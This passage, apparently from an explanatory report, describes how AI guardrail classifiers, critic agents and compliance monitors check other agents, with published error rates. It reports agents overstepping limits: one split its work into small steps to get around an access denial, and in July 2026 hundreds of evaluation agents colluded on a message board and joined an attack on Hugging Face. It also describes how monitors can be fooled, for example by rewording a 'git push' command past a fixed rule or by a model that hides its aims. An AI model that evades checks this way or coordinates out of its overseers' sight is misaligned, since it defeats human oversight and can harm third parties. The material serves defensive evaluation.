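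The main agent still reads the hostile web page, but a separate scanner first looks for planted instructions in tool results and adds a warning. The classifier also checks a task when the main agent delegates it to a second agent. It has to check at the handover because, inside the second agent, the task looks like a request from the user, even if the user never asked for it.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer method. After three consecutive denials, or 20 in total, auto mode stops and asks a person. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent, three random false alarms in a row would be extremely unlikely, so a run of denials suggests a persistent agent or a classifier that lacks some fact about the company's systems. But false alarms alone would bring an agent to the limit of 20 in about 5,000 checked actions.

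In March, Anthropic's rule was to end a run that reached these limits if no person was available. Under the rule in its current documentation, the blocked action in such runs still doesn't go ahead, but the agent keeps working. The change removes a safeguard against an agent that keeps trying new ways to reach the same forbidden result.

### The March 2026 figures

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions:

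| Test set | Error measured | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage examines only the actions the filter has flagged, so it can clear a flag but can't add one. Clearing flags can reduce false alarms but can also increase misses. The figures imply that the stage cleared about 95 percent of the filter's false alarms and wrongly released about 11 percent of the overeager actions the filter had caught.

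Anthropic calls the 17 percent miss rate "the honest number" because it comes from actions that agents actually attempted. The rate reflects about nine misses among 52 actions, too few for a precise estimate. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to the action. For example, a user who said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) had not agreed to overwrite the shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

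A similar error in purchasing would be to treat "get the bearings here this week" as approval for a large delivery charge. More capable models may judge such cases better, but a company can also avoid the problem by requiring each approval to name the supplier, the amount and the invoice.

Whether a 17 percent miss rate is acceptable depends on the alternative. Anthropic considers auto mode a large improvement on no checks, but arguably a step backwards from careful review of every action. A later Anthropic study with 1,053 human testers suggests that few people may review that carefully.

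The figures also describe an older version of the classifier. By November 2026 Anthropic had changed its default model from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Sonnet 5. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that extra information about the user's environment helped cut the miss rate on a different set of synthetic attacks from 12 to 7 percent. Anthropic warns against reading the 7 percent as the miss rate on real traffic, so it doesn't replace the earlier figure of 17 percent. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

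### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI's guardrail agent for Codex relies more heavily on a sandbox, a restricted area in which the coding agent can work freely. By default Codex can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands there, but it can't use the network. It must request approval to cross the sandbox boundary, and Auto-review sends that request to a second AI agent instead of a person.

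A factory could similarly let its purchasing agent compare suppliers and draft orders without interruption, and check its actions only when it tries to send an order or a payment. This boundary provides much of the safety, because mistakes do little harm before an order or payment is sent.

The reviewer considers what the user wanted, the security policy and the likely effect of the action. It receives more information than Anthropic's classifier. According to OpenAI, it normally gets the agent's visible messages and relevant tool results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning, and can look up missing facts without changing anything. The extra information helps it judge whether a job number is real, but also exposes it to persuasive claims and planted instructions.

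After a denial, Codex tells the agent not to pursue the same result by a workaround. The agent must find a much safer method or ask the user. Codex interrupts the agent after three consecutive denials or ten within the last 50 reviews. A moving window suits long tasks better than a fixed total because occasional false alarms eventually drop out of the count.

A user can overrule a denial, but only for one retry of that exact action. The retry goes back to the reviewer, which can refuse again if company policy doesn't allow users to approve that kind of action.

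*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an "illustrative" snapshot of the system inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and stopped and asked the user after the other three.

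Without Auto-review, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone. The snapshot therefore implies 240 times fewer interruptions, close to the "roughly 200x" that OpenAI reports. It shows how much human time the system saves, but not how many of the seven denied actions were harmful or whether any of the 713 approved actions were.

OpenAI tested safety separately, mostly on synthetic cases, because dangerous actions are rare in its own traffic. The reviewer's recall, the share of harmful actions it catches, was 90.3 percent for overeager actions and 99.3 percent for three kinds of attack by planted instructions. The second figure drops to 90.2 percent if it includes attacks that delete or tamper with data, although OpenAI says most of the additional misses were not very serious. On a harder set called MonitoringBench, recall was 96.1 percent, but there a run counted as caught if the reviewer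 would have rejected at least one action in it.

OpenAI's implied miss rate for overeager actions, 9.7 percent, is lower than Anthropic's 17 percent, but OpenAI used synthetic test cases and Anthropic used cases from real sessions. Anthropic's classifier missed 5.7 percent of data leaks in synthetic tests, so the kind of test may explain the whole difference.

Trębacz and colleagues write that Auto-review "should not be treated as a guarantee of security". People and AI systems assigned to attack it found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. They also don't expect Auto-review to catch a model that hides its aims. Such a model could write an innocent-looking request, or do damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer doesn't check.

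### Why most blocked actions are harmless

The earlier example, in which most of a guardrail agent's flags were false alarms, assumed that one action in 100 was harmful. The real share may be much lower. Neither company has published how often its agents attempt something harmful, so the next example assumes 10 harmful actions in every 10,000, with Anthropic's March error rates and every action reaching the classifier.

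Among the 9,990 harmless actions, a 0.4 percent false-alarm rate produces about 40 blocks. Among the ten harmful ones, a 17 percent miss rate leaves about eight blocked and two let through. The classifier therefore blocks about 48 actions, of which only eight, or 17 percent, are harmful. (That this equals the miss rate is a coincidence.)

In general, if h is the share of all actions that are harmful, m the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate:

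Harmful share of blocked actions = h(1 − m) ÷ [h(1 − m) + (1 − h)f]

The result depends heavily on h. If 100 of 10,000 actions are harmful, about 68 percent of the blocked actions would be harmful. If only one is harmful, that share falls to about 2 percent. The same classifier can therefore seem precise when attackers are active and over-cautious in an ordinary week, even though its error rates haven't changed.

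The formula also shows what Anthropic gained from the reasoning stage. With ten harmful actions in 10,000, the averages are:

| | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 849 | 40 |
| Harmful actions blocked | 9.3 | 8.3 |
| Harmful actions let through | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Harmful share of blocked actions | 1.1% | 17% |

The reasoning stage avoids about 810 false alarms but lets one more harmful action through. If a person spent two minutes on each blocked action, the work would take almost 29 hours with the fast filter alone and about an hour and a half with both stages.

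For a coding agent that edits a private project, that is probably a good trade. It looks worse if the extra miss is a $48,000 payment to a fraudster. A company can use different settings for different actions and keep the stricter filter for payments and deletions, which make up a small part of the traffic.

How much a false alarm disrupts work also depends on what happens after the block. Claude Code and Codex first send the agent back to look for another method, so many false alarms lead to a retry and take no human time. This works in programming, where there are often several safe ways to do a job. But if a guardrail wrongly blocks a purchasing agent from paying a correct invoice, the agent has no other honest way to pay it, so a person will have to step in.

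### Fixed rules or a model's judgment

A fixed rule can be tested by an auditor in advance and is more predictable than a model, which may decide two nearly identical cases differently. Trębacz and colleagues describe using a model as giving up determinism to gain expressivity, the ability to apply instructions that are hard to write as code.

Instructions to a model can also be lost. If a user tells Claude Code "don't push", its classifier blocks attempts to send code to the shared repository. But the classifier rereads the conversation at each check, so the restriction is lost if the software shortens a long conversation and drops that message. Anthropic therefore recommends a fixed deny rule for anyone who needs a firm guarantee.

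Predictable rules can still be wrong or too narrow. Anthropic's documentation describes a rule that requires approval before any command beginning with "git push". If the agent inserts an option between the two words, the command does the same thing but no longer matches the rule. A rule that allows a harmless command can also let through a dangerous option that the rule's author never considered. Models cover more of these cases because they can assess what a command would do instead of how it begins.

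Users also write rules that are far too permissive. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its internal users had allowed every command beginning with "python", which permits almost anything a Python program can do. Users usually write such rules to avoid interruptions. A guardrail agent that interrupts less often may therefore make the fixed rules safer too, because users have less reason to weaken them.

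Checking a rule, such as comparing two numbers, takes almost no computing, while each call to a classifier takes much more and makes the agent wait. Claude Code has an optional setting that ignores users' allow rules for shell commands and sends nearly all of those commands to the classifier. Anthropic describes this as trading latency for coverage. But people have to write and maintain rules, which takes more time with every new system and exception.

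In Claude Code, fixed deny rules prevail. They run before the classifier, and nothing the user or the model says can override them. The classifier then applies written rules of its own, in four levels:

1. Hard denials apply even if the user asks for the action. Sending private data outside the company is the main default example.
2. Soft denials block other dangerous actions unless an exception or the user's explicit request applies.
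3. Allow rules make exceptions to the soft denials.
4. A user's request can override the remaining soft denials if it describes the exact action.

A company's soft denials leave a gap, because an employee can override them by adding an allow rule. A company that wants to prohibit something has to use a hard denial or, better still, a fixed deny rule.

For the purchasing agent, fixed rules should decide anything the company can state exactly, such as limits, approved suppliers, duplicate invoices and confirmed bank details. A model can judge whether an unusual charge fits the planner's request, but its approval should never release a payment that a fixed rule would stop.

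### Problems that begin after approval

Even a correct verdict covers only what the guardrail agent could examine at the time. An approved program may behave differently when it runs, and an approved order may become a mistake if the supplier changes the delivery date an hour later.

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, measured this gap with simulated robots. Their system checked actions in advance and monitored them as they ran. Across 1,000 randomised trials, it intercepted 96.2 percent of unauthorised actions, and the other methods that checked in advance did equally well. When conditions changed during an approved action, continuous monitoring had a detection rate of 61.3 percent, while the methods that only checked beforehand detected nothing. Monitoring also cut the share of cases in which the robot carried on unsafely from 100 percent to 22.2 percent.

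The experiment used no physical robots, and a payment finishes much faster than a robot's movement. The comparison is closer for purchasing tasks that last for days, such as a standing order or a delivery in several parts. For these tasks, the guardrail agent would have to check again before each instalment, using the latest invoice and delivery record.

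## Critic agents: challenging another agent's work

A critic agent is meant to catch mistakes that break no rule. Suppose the purchasing agent proposes to spend $18,000 on 600 bearings. The production planner asked for bearings and the supplier is approved, so the guardrail agent has no reason to stop the payment. A critic agent should notice that the factory uses only 50 of these bearings a month, and that the purchasing agent compared one quotation that includes delivery with two that don't.

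### Produce, criticise, revise

The company writes the criteria before the work starts. For the bearing order they might be:

1. The quantity covers no more than three months' use, according to the stock record.
2. The recommendation compares at least three quotations on the same basis, including delivery.
3. Every price matches a document from the supplier.

The purchasing agent drafts a recommendation, and the critic marks each criterion as passed or failed, with evidence for every failure. The purchasing agent can correct an order more easily from "600 ordered, three months' use is 150" than from "quantity too high". After it revises the draft, the critic checks the whole draft again, because a smaller order may lose a volume discount and make a different supplier the cheapest.

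A stopping rule usually ends the exchange when the draft passes every criterion or after a fixed number of rounds. If the rounds run out first, a person receives the latest draft and the remaining objections. Without a limit, the two agents can keep swapping drafts and running up computing costs. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) treats more than three rounds of requested changes as a warning sign in software projects. Stopping early also makes sense if a revision brings back a fault that an earlier one fixed.

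A critic agent with no objections left may have missed something, so its approval shouldn't release the payment. The order still goes to the guardrail agent.

### What the critic should see

The critic needs the original request, the criteria, the draft and the documents the draft is based on. If the critic sees only the purchasing agent's summary of the stock record, it can check the agent's reasoning but not whether the summary is correct.

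The easiest way to add a review is to ask an agent to check its own work at the end of the same conversation. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) compared this with showing a model the same work in a new conversation. In one test, models wrote patches (small code changes) to fix software problems and then rated them. The researchers measured how well the ratings separated patches that passed the project's tests from patches that failed, using AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen passing patch above a randomly chosen failing one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

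The score was 0.99 when the model rated its patch in a new conversation, 0.92 when it did so in a later turn of the same conversation, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in one response. The model mostly inflated its ratings of bad patches. In another test, with malicious instructions planted in the code, self-review made a model five times more likely to approve a patch that followed them.

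Telling a model that it had written the patch made little difference, and longer reasoning didn't consistently help. The bias came mainly from where the work appeared in the conversation. A company can therefore improve self-review considerably by having the same model check its work in a new conversation.

It is less clear whether the critic should see the author's explanation. *Bias in the Loop* (2026), an audit of models that judge code, covers the risk that a confident but flawed justification sways a judge that skims for conclusions. But the critic may need to know why the purchasing agent rejected the cheapest supplier. The critic could record one verdict before reading the explanation and another afterwards. Anyone reading the log can then check whether a new fact or just a persuasive argument changed the verdict.

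### Chrome's User Alignment Critic

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a critic that can block an AI agent's actions in Google's browser. A planning model reads web pages and chooses the next action, such as adding a T-shirt to a shopping cart. Before the browser carries it out, a separate model called the User Alignment Critic checks whether the action serves the user's goal. If the critic vetoes the action, it sends feedback to the planner, which can try another plan or, after repeated failures, return control to the user.

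That makes it a guardrail agent, despite its name, and Google Cloud calls it a "secure gatekeeper". It shares the feedback step with the critic's loop but reviews individual actions instead of a finished piece of work.

The User Alignment Critic receives only metadata about the proposed action and no unfiltered web content, so a malicious page can't give it instructions directly. Parker acknowledges that this leaves it with less context, but argues that its job is also simpler. Like Claude Code's classifier, it may lack a fact it needs, such as whether the price at the checkout is the one the shop advertised. Chrome has other controls for some of these cases. For example, it runs a separate scanner for planted instructions and asks the user to confirm before a purchase.

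Parker gives no miss rate or false-alarm rate for the critic. Google built both the critic and the planner with its Gemini models, so the two could still misunderstand a user's request in the same way.

### Reading the work or testing it

A critic with tools can run a program, give it awkward inputs and compare the results with the request, while a critic that only reads the program has to predict whether it will work. A critic reviewing a purchase could query the stock database and recalculate the invoice. Tools matter most when two agents disagree about a fact, such as how many bearings are in stock, because more discussion won't settle it.

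Tools also bring risks. Running unfamiliar code can have side effects, so the critic needs a sandbox, and it should have read-only access to company records. Tests cover only the cases their author considered. If the agent that wrote a program also writes its tests, it may misread the request the same way in both, and the faulty program will pass. It is safer for a person, or an agent that hasn't seen the program, to write the tests from the original request.

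### Evidence from code review

Most of the evidence about critics comes from software, where developers reviewed one another's code long before they had AI. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, examined 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. More than 95 percent of the AI agents' comments suggested improvements or pointed to possible defects. Human reviewers' comments were more varied and included questions about the author's intentions and explanations of how the project worked.

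The projects adopted 16.6 percent of the code suggestions from AI agents and 56.5 percent of those from people. The adopted AI suggestions also increased the size and complexity of the code more than the adopted human ones did. Developers may ignore a correct suggestion if it is trivial or arrives among many others, so a low adoption rate doesn't prove that the other suggestions were wrong, but each one still takes time to read.

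Little of this activity resembled the loop described above. Between 85 and 87 percent of the reviews that AI agents started ended after the first comment. Only 928 conversations involved an AI agent reviewing AI-written code, and in 94 percent of those the agent was reviewing its own code. The data therefore provide very little evidence about how well an independent critic works.

The same team's larger study of review patterns covers 1.02 million proposed code changes from 207 projects between May 2022 and February 2026. It divides each project's history into three periods: before any generative AI reviewer took part, after the first language model began commenting on code, and after the first agent that could look up project files and run tools joined. The researchers measured speed as days from submission to decision per thousand changed lines. For quality, they counted six kinds of "review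 smells", signs of a poor process such as a missing description or a decision that takes more than two days.

Whether reviews became faster depended on how projects had adopted AI:

| How projects adopted AI reviewers | Share of projects | Days per 1,000 lines before AI | Change once agents took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradually | 46% | 8.5 | 2.5 fewer |
| Quickly, once agents arrived | 32% | 10.4 | 4.5 fewer |
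| Early and heavily, with language models | 22% | 5.4 | No significant change |

In the first two groups, reviews that an agent started or that involved several agents were faster than human-only reviews. But reviews involving AI more often had at least one smell (78 to 94 percent, compared with 69 to 76 percent for human-only reviews). Zhong and colleagues found no pattern of collaboration that consistently beat human-only review on both speed and quality.

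The finding on quality is weaker than it sounds, because most of the difference comes from a smell called "review buddies", in which the same reviewer handles at least half of an author's changes. It appeared in 16 percent of human-only reviews, compared with 53 percent of reviews with agents and 60 percent of those with language models. A company that sends every change to one AI reviewer will have this smell even if the reviewer is excellent. The study doesn't count the bugs that reached users, which would be a better measure of quality.

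The finding on speed may also partly reflect the size of the changes reviewed. Dividing by the number of lines makes reviews of large changes look faster, and agents tended to review larger changes in the two groups where they appeared to save time. A regression that adjusts for the initial size of the change still links these agent reviews with less delay, so size probably isn't the whole explanation. Some of the time saved may also come from lighter human checking. In one case, an agent summarised a bug fix, and the project accepted it after a human reviewer replied, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me."

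Tools that let agents run tests may also have helped. Reviews in which people discussed a change with a language model were slower than human-only reviews in all three groups, while some kinds of agent review were faster in two of them. But models improved between the two periods, and the projects chose when to use AI, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of running tests.

### When both checkers make the same mistake

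Relying on one AI reviewer is risky if it keeps missing the same kind of fault. A second reviewer helps only by catching faults that the first one misses.

Let m₁ and m₂ be the miss rates of two checkers, and r the correlation between their misses. If r is 0, a miss by one reveals nothing about the other. If r is 1, they miss exactly the same faults. The share of faults that both miss is:

Joint miss rate = m₁·m₂ + r·√(m₁(1 − m₁)·m₂(1 − m₂))

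The first term is the rate at which both checkers would miss if they were independent. The second is the covariance, which is how much higher the actual rate is. It equals the correlation times the two standard deviations, and a yes-or-no event with probability m has a standard deviation of √(m(1 − m)).

If each checker misses 10 percent of faults and r is 0.5, the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5 percent. The table shows other correlations for the same pair:

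| Correlation r | Faults both miss | Share of the first checker's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 90% |
| 0.21 | 2.9% | 71% |
| 0.39 | 4.5% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 0.56 | 6.0% | 40% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0% |

At the company with 200,000 actions a day, the first check let through 200 harmful ones. An independent second check with the same miss rate would reduce that to 20. If the two checks' misses had a correlation of 0.5, 110 would still get through.

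The values 0.21, 0.39 and 0.56 come from experiments with AI judges, which are models that grade or compare other models' answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another. The answer that 100 people chose most often counted as correct. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, and all nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, we would expect all nine to be wrong on fewer than one item.

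A formula from survey statistics converts this correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges, where k is the number of judges:

Effective number = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges, and at this correlation, adding more similar judges could raise that number only to about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for its best single member.

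In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to choose the better of two responses. The errors of five small open-weight models, each used with two kinds of prompt, had an average correlation of 0.21. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, the correlation was 0.56. These three models were right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

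Two earlier studies found the same connection between accuracy and shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. This figure is not r, because it leaves out questions that only one model got wrong. The overlap was greater for models from the same company and for more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers, and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

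More accurate models can be the better choice even when their errors are more correlated. Two checkers that each miss 20 percent of faults, with a correlation of 0.2 between their misses, would together miss 7.2 percent. Two that each miss 8 percent, with a correlation of 0.56, would together miss 4.8 percent. However, the second checker contributes less in the more accurate pair: it catches 40 percent of the faults the first one misses, compared with 64 percent in the less accurate pair.

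None of these studies measured critics looking for faults in code or purchases, so their correlations may not apply to a company's own agents.

### Favouring familiar answers

Shared errors also affect how models grade each other, because a judge model tends to mark a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same one. Kim and colleagues found that judges consistently overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from their own company or family.

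Goel and colleagues tested nine AI judges on answers from a range of models. All nine gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. The study did not establish what caused this correlation. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67 percent of a Llama model's. Yet the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the test, answering 51 percent correctly against the smaller Qwen model's 41.

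A judge can favor its own output even when the criteria are clear. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026), judges marked individual criteria as passed or failed, as the critic does in the bearing example. A program could verify every criterion, so the right answers were objective. Some judges were more than 50 percent more likely to wrongly pass a failed criterion when the output was their own. Combining several judges reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

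A model can prefer its own work without being biased. A strong model compared with a much weaker one may prefer its own answers every time because they are better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that some early studies confused this kind of preference with bias. Pombal and colleagues avoid this problem by counting cases where the output had definitely failed.

### Making the critic more independent

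Buying the critic from a different supplier, as many companies would do first, may reduce favouritism towards a model's own family, but it does much less to reduce shared errors. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between Google's Gemini models.

A weaker critic can sometimes add more than a second strong one. The correlation between the errors of leading models and those of small open-weight models was only 0.07. If the main checker misses 8 percent of faults and the small model misses 34 percent, roughly their error rates in that experiment, together they would miss 3.6 percent. Two leading models that each miss 8 percent, with a correlation of 0.56, would miss 4.8 percent. But if the same rates applied to false alarms, and either checker could send work back, the mixed pair would return about 38 percent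 of correct work, against 11 percent for the two leading models. That many false alarms could be acceptable when checking a few large payments but would be exhausting when checking every draft email.

Neither adding more critics of the same kind nor counting their votes more cleverly helps much. The methods Kohli tested, even when they had access to the correct answers, closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

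Giving the critic different information can help more. A critic that reads the stock database itself can catch a wrong figure in the purchasing agent's summary, even if both agents use the same model. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) argues that average measures of independence can overlook a check that is valuable in only a few cases. It describes a system that calls a symbolic verifier, which checks statements by formal logic, when five models split three to two. One extra piece of evidence can change the outcome of a vote that close.

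Executable tests belong in the same category because their results don't depend on a model's judgment. Like a guardrail's fixed rules, they should cover whatever a program can check. In the bearing example, the model then only has to assess whether the quotations are comparable.

A company could also train the critic with rewards for finding real faults. If it rewarded every objection, the critic would learn to invent them. Suppose it instead gives one point for a confirmed fault and deducts c points for a false one. An objection with probability p of being right then has an expected score of p − (1 − p)c, so it is worth raising when:

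p > c ÷ (1 + c)

If the deduction is one point, the critic should object only if a fault is more likely than not. If it is a quarter of a point, the critic should object when the chance of a fault exceeds 20 percent, which may suit large payments. A test, a source document or a person has to confirm the objection. If the purchasing agent's agreement were enough, the critic could score well by raising trivial points that the purchasing agent readily accepts.

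Little evidence exists yet on how much such training would reduce shared errors. Hossain and colleagues trained three small models with reinforcement learning on about 200 pairs of responses. The average error correlation fell from 0.174 to 0.153, and accuracy rose by less than one percentage point. The experiment was brief and used preference judgments, so longer training on confirmed faults might do better.

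A company can measure the effect of any remedy on its own work by giving both checkers the same known faults. Suppose that out of 200 faults, each checker misses 20, including 11 that both miss. The joint miss rate is 5.5 percent, and solving the formula for the correlation r gives 0.5. The company then gives one checker direct access to the stock database. If each checker still misses 20 faults but both miss only four of the same ones, the correlation has fallen to about 0.11.

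## Compliance agents: monitoring against rules over time

Suppose the factory requires three quotations for every large purchase, and the purchasing agent collects three each time. Over a year, the same supplier wins every bearing order, and the same two competitors always quote slightly more. Each order passes the guardrail agent's rules and the critic's criteria. Only a comparison of all the orders suggests that the suppliers may have agreed on their prices.

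A compliance agent checks other agents' actions against rules over time. Somebody must first turn laws and company policies into rules that software can test. The compliance agent then searches the action logs for breaches, including duties that an agent never carried out. A missing action leaves no log entry of its own, so a check on individual entries can't find it.

### Permissions, prohibitions and obligations

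Ordinary access control determines whether an agent may do something. Laws also create duties, such as reporting a payment after making it, and exceptions to those duties. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype, AgenticRei, that handles permissions, duties and exceptions using deontic logic, which deals with what someone may, must or must not do.

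Their fullest example concerns a payments agent that needs a treasury officer's approval for large payments. Adapted to the purchasing agent, the rules might be:

| Kind of rule | What it does | For the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Forbids an action | Don't pay more than $25,000 |
| Permission | Allows an action | Pay a larger sum if the purchasing director has approved it |
| Obligation | Creates a duty | After such a payment, file a report within 15 days |
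| Dispensation | Waives a duty | No report if the supplier is on the finance department's exempt list |

The prohibition and the permission both apply to an approved payment of $48,000. AgenticRei resolves the conflict with a separate priority rule that ranks the director's approval above the general limit. In Cedar, an existing policy language, a prohibition always overrides a permission. A programmer can get AgenticRei's result in Cedar by writing the exception into the prohibition, but Joshi and colleagues prefer a named priority because an auditor can see which rule was meant to prevail.

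A rule can also cover a whole category. In a hospital example, one prohibition on reading protected health information covers genetic test results, because a separate file classifies them as health information. When the hospital adds a new type of record, someone classifies it and the prohibition applies without anyone rewriting the rule. If they misclassify it, the prohibition won't apply.

### A duty that falls due after the payment

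On March 3 the guardrail agent sent the $48,000 payment to the purchasing director for approval. Suppose the director approves it and the money leaves on March 4. AgenticRei would record the reporting duty and its March 19 deadline before returning the payment result to the agent. If no evidence of a report arrived by then, it would alert a person. A check on March 4 could not find this breach, because the agent would not yet have broken any rule.

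Joshi and colleagues distinguish between creating a duty and fulfilling it. The software creates the duty to file a report every time, whatever the language model does, but the agent may still fail to file it or file a useless one. The prototype tracks the deadline, but its designers are still working out what should count as proof. They propose a signed digital receipt from the report's recipient. This is better evidence than the agent's own note that it filed the report, but it only proves that a report arrived, and the figures in it could still be wrong.

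AgenticRei also stores a fingerprint of the rules in force at each decision, so an auditor in December can find out which limit applied in March. This helps with what Joshi and colleagues call authority creep, in which a company starts an agent as a cautious pilot and raises its limits in small steps until the agent has far more authority than anyone deliberately gave it. After four increases of 20 percent, a $25,000 limit becomes $51,840, and the $48,000 payment no longer needs approval. If the limit is recorded as a rule, a compliance agent can compare it with the original and report the total increase.

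There is little evidence for AgenticRei so far. Its decisions took less than 10 milliseconds on a single machine, but Joshi and colleagues haven't measured how many breaches it finds in a working company, and the prototype only simulates checking digital approvals. They also acknowledge that existing policy languages can imitate an obligation with a second rule that looks for the later report. That could be enough for a company with one reporting duty, but the case for a dedicated language is stronger when there are hundreds with different deadlines and exceptions.

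### Checking the translation of a law

The paper's reporting rule also shows how translating a rule into code can go wrong. In the text, the rule requires the payments agent to file a Currency Transaction Report under the US Bank Secrecy Act for payments above the legal reporting threshold. The code applies the rule to every payment with treasury approval, without checking the amount or whether the payment was in cash. The law requires banks to file these reports for cash transactions above $10,000, so a company that used the code for bank transfers would file reports the law doesn't require.

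Joshi and colleagues present the code as a simplified illustration, so its gaps matter little. In a real system, such gaps would be hard to notice because the software would run normally and the rules don't contradict one another.

Joshi and colleagues say that writing such rules takes expertise in both governance and formal logic. They suggest that a language model could draft the rules from ordinary text, with formal verification of the result. Verification can prove that two rules never conflict, or that every approved payment triggers a report, but not that the law requires the report.

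Somebody who knows the law has to confirm that. The paper doesn't assign the job, but a sensible division is for a lawyer or compliance officer to approve the interpretation and an engineer to confirm that the code carries it out. Before seeing the code, the lawyer can write test cases, such as $9,000 in cash, $12,000 in cash from an exempt customer and $48,000 by bank transfer, and state the correct result for each. The engineer then runs them. The bank transfer case would have exposed the error in the example.

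Each rule should carry the name of the person who approved it, the passage of law it comes from and the date. When the law changes, the company can find the rules it needs to review.

Some legal phrases can't be translated exactly into rules that a compliance agent can test. For example, "without undue delay" doesn't specify a number of days. The company can choose a number, but the agent then tests the company's interpretation, and a court may disagree with it. Alternatively, a language model can assess each case and pass the doubtful ones to a lawyer.

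### OpenAI's monitor for its coding agents

It is also hard to write exact rules for misconduct that can take many forms, such as working around a restriction. To catch it, companies can have a language model read the logs. OpenAI built such a system for the coding agents its employees use and published an account of it in March 2026. The details here come from Tarre (2026), *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*.

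The monitor, based on GPT-5.4 Thinking, received the full record of each session, including user and developer messages, the agent's replies and private reasoning, and every tool call with its result. It looked for conduct that conflicted with what the user wanted or with OpenAI's security and compliance rules. Within 30 minutes of a session's end, it categorized any suspicious case, rated its severity and alerted staff.

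In five months the monitor reviewed tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 of them, or roughly seven a day, triggered alerts of moderate severity, which went to safety and security staff. Many of these alerts came from employees deliberately testing the system. No real session reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious conduct such as coherent scheming.

In one case, an agent received an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it. It split its work into small steps so that none looked suspicious, much as the purchasing agent split a payment. It then switched to a permitted method. OpenAI found that its instructions had encouraged this behavior and rewrote them. Similar incidents became less frequent but didn't stop.

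OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't yet measure with confidence what share of cases the monitor missed in real traffic. The monitor flagged every incident that employees had reported separately, and found others. But employees can report only what they notice, so those incidents were probably among the easier ones to detect. The monitor also scored perfectly in a test where agents tried to sabotage code, but OpenAI considers that test easier than real use in several respects.

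The delay also depended on the length of the session, because the monitor waited for the session to end before reviewing it. In a three-day session, the monitor would not review even the first action until the third day was over.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

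OpenAI had several chances to notice. The following dates come from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026):

| Date | Warning | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team observed an agent using a message board, and agents with forbidden internet access | The leaders of the July security response didn't know about the board |
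| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to a message board | On-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| July 4–5 | The agents' activity caused an outage, and OpenAI opened a security incident | Staff repaired the service and evaluations resumed |
| July 19 | A security alert flagged unusual activity | OpenAI began stopping the runs, and connected them to the attack the next day |

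Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the intrusion on July 16, four days before OpenAI made the connection.

The monitors that read agents' reasoning were not running on these evaluations. In March, OpenAI had said that less than 0.1 percent of its internal coding traffic went unmonitored. That figure covered employees' use of coding agents, not evaluations, where the company had deliberately reduced other safeguards. In August, OpenAI also described its coverage of coding agents more loosely, as "a significant majority" of their use. A company that reports 99.9 percent coverage should therefore list the kinds of work that figure excludes.

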